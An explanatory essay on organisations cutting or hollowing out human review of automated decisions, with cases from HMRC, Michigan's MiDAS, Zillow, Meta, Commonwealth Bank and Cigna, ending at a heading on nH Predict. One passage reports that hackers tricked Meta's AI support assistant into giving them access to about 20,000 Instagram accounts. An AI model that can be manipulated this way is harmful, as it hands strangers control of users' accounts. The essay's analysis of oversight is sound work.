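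The British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, and parents who move abroad usually lose their entitlement. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the details of a random sample of 200,000 claimants to the Home Office, which compared them with airline data and identified for HMRC those who seemed to have left the country for at least 12 weeks. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC investigated 4,183 of these matches and found 2,245 of the claimants ineligible. The other 1,938 were about 1 per cent of the sample but 46 per cent of the people investigated. HMRC also stopped payments to claimants who did not reply, so the 2,245 may include a few eligible people.

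### The check HMRC dropped

HMRC knew about these false matches and had a check for them. The airline data recorded people's plans to travel, so they could include someone who had cancelled a trip. During the pilot, experienced staff searched payroll tax records for signs that a claimant was still working in Britain, and dropped the case if they found any. This search cleared 527 of the 4,183 matches, or about one in eight. Ignoring any ineligible people it wrongly cleared, the check was worth making if preventing one wrongful suspension was worth at least about eight times the cost of a search.

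HMRC did not make this calculation. In May 2025, operational staff, analysts and policy staff held a workshop to prepare for the full rollout and decided to move the payroll check from the start of the process to the end. In August, HMRC began opening cases, immediately suspending each claimant's payments and asking for proof of residence. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. Public complaints led staff to run a simpler version of the payroll check on these cases, which cleared 5,327 of them. HMRC confirmed another 8,829 as eligible, so at least 59 per cent of the people whose payments it had suspended were eligible or showed signs of still working in Britain.

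The auditors found that 38 per cent of the rollout's cases were ineligible, compared with 54 per cent in the pilot. HMRC attributes the fall to letting claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone, which probably made it easier to pass. Dropping the early payroll check does not explain it, since both percentages include the people whom payroll records cleared. The Home Office had also searched five years of travel records instead of 12 months, a change that HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

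HMRC had told the board overseeing the data sharing that the pilot had exceeded its objectives. The pilot's best-known result was that 61 per cent of enquiries had found an ineligible claimant, but staff opened those enquiries only after the payroll check had removed some false matches. The figure measured the travel data and the check together, so it could not show how well the travel data would work alone.

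However, there is little sign that HMRC dropped the check because its leaders trusted the data too much. The Treasury said in a written answer (UK Parliament, 2025) that HMRC had excluded the check to "streamline the process". HMRC told the National Audit Office that the main reason was staffing. The experienced employees it had planned to use were not available in time, and it judged the payroll search too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. No senior official was responsible for the whole project, and nobody formally assessed the risk of the change. HMRC also said that its employees, not an automated system, decided each suspension, but they did so without the payroll search.

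HMRC reinstated the early check when it restarted the work in March 2026, and now gives claimants at least a month to reply before suspending their payments. It still estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. Using travel data was probably a good idea, and the payroll check would have spared thousands of eligible families a suspension while keeping most of that saving.

### How removing a review hides the errors

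Reviewers prevent and record errors. An organisation that removes its reviewers loses both functions, so the number of errors it knows about can fall while the number it makes stays the same. Suppose the invented agency makes a million decisions with a true error rate of 3 per cent, and 5 per cent of the people affected by a released error complain.

| | With reviewers | Without reviewers |
|---|---|---|
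| Errors the system makes | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Errors reviewers catch | 18,000 | 0 |
| Errors released | 12,000 | 30,000 |
| Complaints about released errors | 600 | 1,500 |
| Errors the agency has on record | 18,600 | 1,500 |

Released errors rise by 150 per cent while recorded errors fall by 92 per cent. A director who divides recorded errors by decisions will see the apparent error rate fall from 1.86 per cent to 0.15 per cent, and the lower rate seems to confirm that she was right about the system. But the earlier rate was already more than twice the break-even rate, so she was wrong. She could have learned this before removing the review by asking the reviewers how many decisions they corrected.

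Complaints rise in this example from 600 to 1,500, and an attentive manager would notice. But people complain only if they know that a decision is wrong, believe that complaining will help and can find the right form. HMRC tracked complaints about its Child Benefit checks as a whole, and these did not increase during the rollout. However, the National Audit Office found that weekly telephone calls from affected claimants rose from 132 in the week of 15 September 2025 to 3,205 in the week of 27 October, and only part of this rise came from the growing number of cases. HMRC also pointed out that it had paid little compensation, with £3,200 going to 51 people by April 2026. That is about one payment for every 280 people it had suspended and later cleared.

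### MiDAS

The gap between known errors and actual errors was far larger at Michigan's unemployment agency. In October 2013 the agency began using the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud and assess penalties. A state technology department described the system as designed to work without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). In many cases MiDAS issued the finding of fraud with no employee involved. The agency ended this practice in August 2015, assigned every fraud decision to trained staff, and later reviewed the old cases.

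*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the results of a staff review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The computer system, MiDAS, had decided 40,195 of them alone, and the agency reversed 85 per cent of these. MiDAS had referred the other 22,589 to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44 per cent of those. The 93 per cent error rate given in many accounts of MiDAS covers only the first batch of more than 20,000 computer-only cases (Associated Press, 2017).

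The percentages imply about 44,000 reversals. Over the same period, appeals had resolved only 4,955 fraud cases. Even if every appeal had succeeded, they would have revealed only about a tenth of the findings the agency eventually abandoned. People found the rest by reviewing the files again.

The gap between 85 and 44 per cent is a poor measure of how much the investigators helped. The computer chose which cases to refer, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The review also covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty. It left out the accusations that investigators dropped, so nobody can use it to calculate what share of unsound accusations they caught. The 44 per cent does show that many unsound findings got past them. One reason was a flawed method. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*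 (2017), an interim report on the referred cases, found that 72 per cent of reversals involved wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter to show that someone had worked while claiming benefits. The averages could not show which weeks the person had worked. An investigator who accepted the method would have reached the same wrong conclusion as the computer.

In most reversed cases, according to the agency, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS's mistake in calling these overpayments fraud mattered a great deal to claimants, because a fraud finding brought penalties. In August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. Claimants had meanwhile brought a class action accusing the agency of seizing their pay and tax refunds without due process (State of Michigan, 2022).

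None of these documents shows how accurate Michigan's leaders believed MiDAS to be. The leaders had a strong financial motive to pursue overpayments cheaply. According to an explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the state cut spending by $3 billion between 2009 and 2011, and in 2010 its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. Leaders under that pressure may have automated fraud decisions without a firm view of the error rate.

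### When removing the review is right

The same rule often favours removing the review. In the invented agency, if the system gets only 0.1 per cent of decisions wrong, each $4 review prevents an average loss of 48 cents. If each error costs $50, the review prevents an average loss of only 90 cents, even at an error rate of 3 per cent. Checking every automated choice of which form letter to send would probably cost more than it saves.

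Delay can matter as much as wages, though people who defend human review often leave it out. If waiting for a reviewer costs the average claimant $10, the full cost of each review is $14 and the break-even error rate rises to 2.9 per cent. An agency that keeps the review when the error rate is below 2.9 per cent makes many people with correct claims wait so that a few can avoid an error.

A review can also fail because reviewers catch too few errors. If the agency's reviewers caught 10 per cent of errors and the error rate were 3 per cent, the review would prevent only $2.40 of losses per decision. Catch rates can fall over time as reviewers get used to a system that is usually right, so a review that was once worth its cost may no longer be. But the agency should find out why reviewers miss errors before dismissing the reviewers, since giving them more time or better information may cost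 little.

Reviewers can make the results worse. If a system gets 0.5 per cent of a million decisions wrong, it makes 5,000 errors. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of these and wrongly overturn 0.5 per cent of the correct decisions will fix 3,000 errors and introduce 4,975, leaving 6,975 wrong decisions instead of 5,000.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, people made the final decision after seeing an AI's output. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In experiments where the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations. Where the person was better, the combination outperformed the person alone by 0.46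 standard deviations.

In two tasks from one of those experiments, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, but human involvement had opposite effects. People alone were right 55 per cent of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, and their involvement lowered the AI's accuracy to 69 per cent. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, and together with the AI they reached 90 per cent, removing nearly two-thirds of the AI's errors. Human review can therefore be harmful in one task and very valuable in another, even when the AI is equally accurate in both. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

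Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a similar analysis of generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, covering 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two, by 0.35 standard deviations. Combining people with AI is evidently still a problem, even with better models. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though that pattern may have other causes.

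AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this second analysis, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. They call this a sanity check, which is fair, because finding no mistakes in 30 papers would not rule out an error rate of nearly 10 per cent. The results also varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular office.

These studies are good evidence against assuming that a human check always helps, but weaker evidence for removing a particular check, because many of them measured accuracy and the break-even rule depends on cost. In the example where reviewers raised the number of wrong decisions from 5,000 to 6,975, the errors they fixed would have cost $2.4 million at $800 each, while the ones they introduced cost about $1 million at $200 each. The review reduced the total harm even though it made the agency less accurate,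 but the reduction was too small to cover the reviewers' pay.

An organisation can also remove only part of a review. Suppose 98 per cent of the agency's million decisions are ordinary, with an error rate of 0.5 per cent, and the other 2 per cent are unusual, with an error rate of 40 per cent. The overall rate is about 1.3 per cent, so by the break-even rule the agency should review everything rather than nothing. That would cost $4 million and prevent about $6.2 million of losses. But reviewing only the 20,000 unusual cases would cost $80,000 and prevent $3.8 million, a much larger net gain. The agency could also have reviewers check a random 1 per cent of the ordinary cases for about $39,000. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, they would find about 29 errors a year. If the rate rose to 3 per cent, they would find about 176, and the director could see from the increase that she needed the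 full review again.

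## Companies that cut human review: Zillow, Meta and Commonwealth Bank

Companies seldom publish the error rates and catch rates that the break-even rule requires. Outsiders judging whether a company was right to cut a review usually have to rely on executives' claims, leaked documents, employees' complaints and later results. Zillow, a property website, went on to lose hundreds of millions of dollars. The results at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, are much less clear, and the company may well have been right to automate some of its reviews. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced job cuts because of an AI system and withdrew them a month later, but those employees may not have been doing much checking.

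### Zillow Offers

Zillow's website gives an automated estimate, the Zestimate, of what a home is worth. In 2018 the company began buying houses, making light repairs and reselling them at a markup. This business, Zillow Offers, could work only if Zillow paid the right price. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in November 2021 that two groups of people at first checked the software's work. Local estate agents came up with their own price for a house, which Zillow compared with the algorithm's, and a team of property experts at its Seattle headquarters vetted the offers.

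Rich Barton, a Zillow co-founder who returned as chief executive in February 2019, wanted the company to buy and sell 5,000 homes a month within five years. Under him, Zillow minimised both checks to send out offers faster, which also saved money. In 2020 he told investors that the company's progress was "just the machines getting smarter". In February 2021 Zillow went further in some markets and made the Zestimate its initial offer, without the adjustment a pricing expert would previously have made. The company said in a press release that this showed "the confidence we have in the Zestimate".

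These statements appear in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2022), an early ruling by the US District Court for the Western District of Washington in a shareholder lawsuit. At that stage the judge had to treat the shareholders' allegations as true, so the ruling is better evidence of what executives said in public than of what they did in private. A person familiar with the company, quoted in The Real Deal's *Humans vs machines*, said Zillow still used pricing specialists, and occasionally agents, to settle discrepancies.

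The Zestimate's median error was as high as 14 per cent in its early days. By 2021 it had fallen to 2 per cent for homes already listed for sale and 6.9 per cent for other homes. The asking price makes a listed home's value much easier to estimate, but a company that buys directly from owners often doesn't have one. A median error of 6.9 per cent means that half the estimates are off by more than that, which is $27,600 on a $400,000 house. Yet Zillow aimed to keep its average result within 2 per cent of breaking even, or $8,000 on the same house. Its offers also drew on price forecasts and sometimes on an expert's opinion, so they may have been more accurate than the Zestimate alone, but they had little room for error.

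Overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out when a company buys houses, because owners are more likely to accept high offers. Suppose a company bids on 1,000 houses worth $400,000 each, and half of its bids are 5 per cent too high and half 5 per cent too low. If owners accept 60 per cent of the high bids and 20 per cent of the low ones, the company buys 300 houses for $20,000 too much and 100 for $20,000 too little. It overpays by an average of $10,000 per house, or 2.5 per cent, even though its bids were right on average. Local agents can prevent some of the worst purchases because they know things like which houses back on to a railway line.

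### Project Ketchup

In early 2021, house prices rose faster than Zillow's forecasting models had predicted, so its offers were too low and it missed its buying targets. Managers responded with a programme called Project Ketchup, named for Zillow's effort to catch up with its rival Opendoor. According to a 2024 ruling in the shareholders' case, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group*, purchasing managers raised the algorithm's prices by as much as 7 per cent. According to an earlier ruling, from 2022, the average increase was between 4 and 8 per cent, and the new offers were well above what Zillow's own pricing analysts had recommended. Redfin, a competitor, had started making more cautious offers in March.

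Zillow bought almost 10,000 homes in the third quarter of 2021, more than twice as many as in the second. It had bought only 4,162 in all of 2020. According to a Business Insider report relayed by Inman, a property news site, an employee in southern California said that Zillow was buying 74 per cent of the homes whose owners asked for an offer in this period. Executives had wanted 50 to 60 per cent, but the employee said that no one slowed the buying. Such a high acceptance rate suggested that the offers were too generous, and anyone tracking it could have seen this without inspecting the houses.

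Zillow was also trying to pay its repair contractors less, and some of them stopped taking its jobs. Houses sat longer before being repaired, and the median time Zillow held a home before selling it rose from about 50 days in March to 84 in October. One employee estimated that holding a house cost $225 a day. At that rate, the extra 34 days cost $7,650, almost enough to move a $400,000 house from breaking even to below Zillow's target range.

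On 2 November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers. It wrote down the homes it owned or had agreed to buy by as much as $569 million, about $30,000 each, and cut about 2,000 jobs, a quarter of its workforce. The business had lost more than $380 million in the third quarter, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021).

### Was the software faulty or misused?

Bloomberg Businessweek spoke to current and former employees, competitors and business partners, and concluded that Zillow's home-buying venture failed because the company misused a reasonable tool, not because of bad data or faulty code. Its rivals ran similar businesses with similar software but kept more human checks. Redfin's specialists reviewed the comparison behind every offer, and its inspectors visited every home. Orchard, a start-up that lends against people's existing homes, relied on its automated valuation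 about 70 per cent of the time and used people for the rest, including homes with too few comparable sales nearby. Zillow's chief financial officer, Allen Parker, told analysts that the company had decided it needed to buy faster, even though its pricing model was not keeping up.

Fortune (2022) gives more of the blame to the algorithm. By spring 2021 it was predicting prices poorly in an overheated market, and analysts told the magazine that Zillow overpaid because it trusted its own inflated estimates. In October 2021 Zillow blamed shortages of labour and supplies for its decision to stop buying homes, but two weeks later it said it had been "unable to predict future pricing of homes to a level of accuracy" that would make the business safe.

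The two views can be reconciled. Zillow's forecasts were at first too low, and an algorithm that bids too low misses purchases rather than losing money. Managers then raised bids across the board on thousands of houses, although probably only some of the original bids were far off. Much of the overpayment therefore came from people overriding the software. Those managers were either overconfident in their own forecast that prices would keep rising or not very concerned about being wrong.

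Zillow may have overpaid for homes on purpose, which it could have done without overrating its software. Project Ketchup was partly meant to lose some money at first to gain market share, and an accountant told Business Insider that managers seemed unconcerned as more homes sold at a loss. But Barton told investors that the risk of getting prices wrong was greater than he had expected. He had at least been too sure of how large the errors could be, which is a form of overprecision.

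Rising prices would have helped to hide the problem. In the second quarter of 2021, Zillow made nearly 6 per cent on each home it sold, well above its target of breaking even, give or take 2 per cent. Its chief operating officer, Jeremy Wacksman, acknowledged in September that much of this came from the rising market. If a company overpays for a house by 3 per cent and prices rise by 6 per cent before it sells, it still makes money, so an executive who looks only at profits can mistake a rising market for accurate pricing.

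Keeping the original checks would probably have reduced the losses. A $500 valuation by an agent pays for itself if it lowers the average overpayment by more than that, and Zillow's write-down was about 60 times that amount per home. But the agents would have needed the authority to lower offers. According to the shareholders, Zillow still had pricing analysts during Project Ketchup, and managers bid above the analysts' recommendations. If so, the analysts' work was a *nominal review*, in which the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome.

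Zillow is still contesting the shareholders' claim that it misled them. Bloomberg Law's *Zillow's Appeal of Investor Class Status Stumbles Before Court* reports that Zillow's lawyer argued investors already knew about the company's pricing difficulties while its share price was stable.

### Meta's product reviews and approval by default

Until 2025, Meta's risk assessors, nearly all of them human, had to approve each new feature or update before its release. They considered whether the change might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* reported, citing internal documents, that the company would soon automate up to 90 per cent of these assessments.

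Under Meta's new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and, in most cases, receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies risk areas and sets requirements for the launch. The team itself confirms that it has met the requirements before it releases the product. People still review some projects before launch, including those that involve new risks or where the team wants more advice, but the team decides whether to ask for this review. Meta audits the automated decisions afterwards.

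Meta's new process is an example of *approval by default*, a rule under which a decision or product goes ahead unless something triggers a human check. A product that nobody has examined can now reach billions of people, whereas the old process would have kept it unreleased. When every launch needed a reviewer's approval, a shortage of reviewers delayed products, and product managers had good reason to complain. Now a shortage delays only the few projects that still go to reviewers, so the company can cut reviewers without managers noticing much effect.

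Meta's system relies on product teams to recognise new risks and ask for a human review. A team that overlooks a risk has no reason to ask, and the questionnaire may not help if its designers overlooked the risk too. The teams also have an interest in the decision, because Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not primarily judge them on privacy. He had seen earlier self-assessments turn into box-checking exercises that missed significant risks, though he also thought that Meta could usefully automate some of its reviews.

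Later audits can make up for part of this. Suppose a company approves 1,000 changes automatically, and 20 of them contain a serious problem. If auditors re-examine 100 at random and never miss a problem, they will find about two of the 20, after those changes have reached users. There is about a 12 per cent chance that they will find none. Finding two would suggest that about 2 per cent of approvals are bad and show the company what to fix in its questionnaire. But unless the auditors look further, the other 18 changes will stay in use until somebody complains.

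Approval by default is a sensible rule for the many minor changes that a company can undo, but a poor one for the few that can do permanent damage. If an update makes a menu confusing, engineers can reverse it the next day, but withdrawing an update that exposes users' private messages will not make those messages private again.

### Meta's defence of the new process

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still using human expertise for "novel and complex issues". That could be true even with 90 per cent of assessments automated, since most changes to an app are probably trivial. Reviewers who have to approve every change have less time for the dangerous ones. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought automation could reduce duplicated effort, as long as people continued to check the system.

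The internal documents raise some doubt about how Meta would define low risk. They show that it was considering automated reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and "integrity", a category that covers violent content and falsehoods. A change in one of these areas can still be minor, but if software wrongly judges it to be minor from a product team's answers, the change will skip the human review that might have caught the error.

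In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk organisation. Most of those laid off reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push*, which draws on a New York Times report. Michel Protti, the company's chief privacy officer for products, told employees that replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more consistent, automated process had produced more accurate and reliable results. Low-risk updates would go through automated review and a later audit, while people would continue to assess those with high or novel risks.

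Protti may be right that software is more consistent than human reviewers. Two reviewers can easily ask for different safeguards on similar products, while software that applies the same rules will treat them alike. Without a measured error rate, it is harder to judge whether the results are more accurate. A consistent system can also repeat the same mistake across every product it approves, as the Australian pension software did with retirement savings.

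The memo does not show what Meta's leaders believed about the technology. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* points out that the published parts mention automation but not AI. It suggests that Meta might simply have needed fewer people because it had hired heavily and its procedures had matured. The Week reports a different explanation, that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing down products. An executive with that complaint could favour automated review even while expecting it to miss more risks.

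Neither NPR nor The Week links a specific harm to the new process. This is only weak evidence that the process works, because NPR's report appeared while Meta was still introducing it, and missed privacy risks can take years to emerge. The change also does not apply equally to products for the European Union, whose oversight was to remain with Meta's Irish headquarters. An order from the US Federal Trade Commission still requires Meta to conduct privacy reviews.

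### Meta's content moderators

Meta also employs people, many of them through contractors, to decide whether posts, advertisements and accounts break its rules. These moderators act as reviewers when they check something that software has flagged or consider an appeal. But those who are first to look at a user's complaint make the original decision, and replacing them with AI removes a check only if nobody else will look at the result.

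In 2025 Meta was using language models mainly to help moderators decide which posts to review. It reported that the models were starting to outperform people in some policy areas. It also said it used them to clear posts it was highly confident were harmless, so reviewers could concentrate on posts more likely to break its rules. The fictional agency in the previous section similarly sent only unusual claims to reviewers.

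The following March, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) that it would introduce more advanced systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Those contractors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta promised to use the new systems only once they had consistently outperformed its existing methods. People would continue to make the most serious decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

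In early tests, the AI found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. It also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught, and it works in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online. If these results hold up in use, keeping the old system would leave more people exposed to fraud.

By June, language models had replaced about half of Meta's human reviews, and the company planned to raise the share above 90 per cent for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises these figures, which the Financial Times first reported. This schedule is much quicker than "the next few years" had suggested. One insider complained that the models still removed harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid change.

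According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, people with knowledge of the plan said its main purpose was to help pay for Meta's enormous investment in AI, and that it would save billions of dollars. Meta denies this and cites the quality of the results. Meta's wider plans for 2026 included Project OT, a scheme to give AI much of its employees' daily work, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*.

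In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" were now running moderation. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24.com, 2026) says layoffs had reduced some groups by half or two-thirds. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), summarising the same report, says instead that some teams kept half or two-thirds of their staff. The employees said that the AI missed nuance, especially outside English, and that users found it harder than before to get mistakes corrected. One had tried to raise a problem with other teams and found that they no longer existed.

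Meta rejected this account. It said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people on average when acting against content, and found 10 per cent more real violations. It added that users could appeal.

### What Meta's averages leave open

Meta's figures and its employees' complaints could both be accurate. The following invented numbers show how results can improve by 13 per cent on average but worsen in languages other than English.

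| Posts | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|
| In English | 800 | 600 |
| In other languages | 200 | 270 |
| All posts | 1,000 | 870 |

In this example the AI makes 25 per cent fewer mistakes in English and 35 per cent more in other languages. A company that saw these figures could automate moderation in English and keep human moderators for the other languages, but one that saw only the total would have no reason to treat them differently. Outsiders can't tell whether anything like this is happening at Meta unless it publishes its results by language and type of content.

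It is also hard to tell from a relative figure how many mistakes remain. A 13 per cent improvement would reduce wrongful removals from 10 to 8.7 in every 100 posts acted on, or from 1 to 0.87 if people made fewer mistakes to begin with. The total could still rise, because AI can examine far more posts than people can. An employee who deals with complaints would then see more wrongful removals, even though each decision was more likely to be right.

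Wrongly removing a news report during an election may affect many more people than wrongly removing a holiday photograph, so an average that counts both mistakes equally can improve while the total harm grows. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. This fits the employees' account, but the numbers are tiny for a company of Meta's size. They may also have risen because more people learned where to report a takedown, and some of the accounts may have broken the rules.

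The Decoder reported in June that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The same article already contained the figures of 13 and 10 per cent that Meta attributed to its "latest tests" in November. New tests may have produced the same figures, but if Meta was repeating the old ones, they may describe a model it no longer uses.

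Tests can also miss people who set out to deceive the system. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) notes that hackers had recently broken into about 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access. The assistant handles account support and does not moderate posts, so the breach doesn't measure the moderation system's accuracy. But scammers and drug dealers also look for weaknesses in moderation, and once they find one, they can use it thousands of times before average accuracy changes much.

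Even if the 13 per cent figure were perfectly reliable, it could not settle under the break-even rule whether someone should check the AI's decisions, because it only compares AI with people. Meta still promises human review for appeals against disabled accounts, where a mistake does the user serious harm. That promise means little unless Meta has enough reviewers to consider the appeals properly, and its employees say this part of the system is getting worse.

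### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In June 2025, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, introduced an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line. The bot finds out what callers want and passes them to a suitable specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bank said that automating simple queries would free its staff for more complex ones. In July it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs.

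Commonwealth Bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. Employees said calls were increasing, and according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

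In August the bank withdrew the cuts. It told Information Age, a technology magazine, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs had not been redundant. It apologised to the 45 employees, who could stay, move to another job at the bank or leave with a payment. It also said it was reviewing its internal processes. The union said managers admitted they had not properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for several months.

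The bank's claim about the bot may still have been true. If, for example, customers made 5,000 more calls a week than before and the bot handled 2,000 of them, staff would still have had 3,000 more to answer. The bank's mistake would then have been to assume that because the bot was taking some calls, staff had fewer to answer than before.

Even on the bank's own figure, the case for cutting 45 jobs looks weak. If the jobs were full time, at 38 hours each, they provided 1,710 hours of work a week. That is about 51 minutes for each of the 2,000 calls, which is very long for the simple queries the bot was supposed to handle. The bank may have counted other savings, such as shorter calls once the bot had identified the problem, but anyone checking the proposal could have quickly done this sum and asked what else was included.

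Managers evidently overestimated how much work the bot would save, which is different from overestimating its accuracy. A bot can direct every caller correctly and still leave staff with too many calls. Cost may also have mattered more than any belief about AI. The union accused the bank of presenting job cuts as innovation, and Information Age notes that the bank had recently been hiring engineers in India after dismissing hundreds of Australian workers.

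It is also unclear whether the cuts would have removed any oversight. Cutting front-line staff reduces oversight only if those staff caught errors or reported them to someone who could act. Resetting a caller's password is just a service, but an employee who notices that a dozen callers that morning were charged the same fee twice, and tells the team that runs the billing software, is helping to oversee that software. Services Australia's internal auditors found in 2019 that the agency depended heavily on its staff for this kind of warning, so a similar cut there would have weakened its ability to find software errors.

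The published accounts of Commonwealth Bank's decision concern workload, and do not show that the 45 employees had a role in catching faults. They were a small part of a contact centre workforce of about 2,400. Some of them probably did notice faults, as people who talk to customers all day tend to, and they would have been well placed to hear from callers whom the bot had sent to the wrong specialist. A bank could estimate what it would lose by counting the faults it first learned about from its call centre.

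Job cuts have continued across Australian banking. Commonwealth Bank will probably have cut 1,000 jobs by the end of 2026, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026), though banks have also been moving work overseas. In October, National Australia Bank announced 1,500 cuts, some of them in its technology, risk and compliance divisions. Ed Husic, who chairs the parliamentary committee that oversees the banks, called this "frankly disturbing". Cuts in those divisions are more likely to weaken oversight than cuts in a call centre, because a large part of risk and compliance work is finding other people's mistakes.

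## Why the remaining reviewers catch fewer errors

An organisation can keep all its reviewers and still lose most of the benefit. They catch fewer errors if they have too little time, if they get used to a system that is usually right, or if they gain nothing by finding a mistake. At worst, someone still signs each decision without having checked it. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls this "fictional human oversight" and argues that such failures are especially dangerous because they weaken the people who would have caught later errors. The paper offers a framework and no new measurements, but two American health insurers provide detailed examples. Both companies deny the main accusations, and no court has yet decided who is right.

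### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In many US states, an insurer can't refuse a claim on medical grounds until a company doctor has reviewed it. ProPublica, which investigated the insurer Cigna in 2023 with The Capitol Forum, reported that processing such a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna found it less expensive to pay small claims than to deny them.

More than a decade ago, a team at Cigna led by Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, found a cheaper way to refuse claims. The team listed the tests and treatments Cigna would accept for each diagnosis. Software called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) compares claims with the list and marks mismatches for denial, and a company doctor signs the denials in batches. PxDx applies fixed rules, so it is much simpler than the AI systems now on sale.

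Internal documents show that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit."

Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, but the reviews still appear to have been very short. According to the monthly scorecard Cigna gave its doctors, one of them denied 121,000 claims in January and February. If she had worked eight hours a day for 40 days and done nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

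Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that it had created the system to speed up payment of routine claims. In a *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025) filed in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, Cigna said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. But the software had already compared the procedure and diagnosis with Cigna's policy, so a doctor who repeats the comparison will catch few errors that the software missed. Former employees also said the doctors did not see patients' records.

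One patient, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

Cigna's leaders seem to have based their decisions on cost, with some knowledge of the effect on patients, and there is little sign that they overestimated the software's accuracy. Muney told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. In 2014, when Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. In the same presentation, Cigna warned of "a negative customer experience". In another document, it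 estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

Muney also said the list was meant to stop unnecessary or even harmful care. If the list is sound, a slower review would change few decisions, and Cigna may have been right to save the money. So the evidence that the review was nominal is much stronger than the evidence that many denials were wrong.

In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a proposed class action over PxDx to continue. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he rejected Cigna's argument that it met its health plans' requirements "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He dismissed a claim for wrongful denial of benefits because the patients had not identified the terms that entitled them to payment. At that stage he was deciding only whether their allegations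 were plausible. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in the same court. Both sides asked for a deadline of 29 October for the patients' request to sue as a class, and the court's earlier schedule set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### nH Predict and the 1 per cent target

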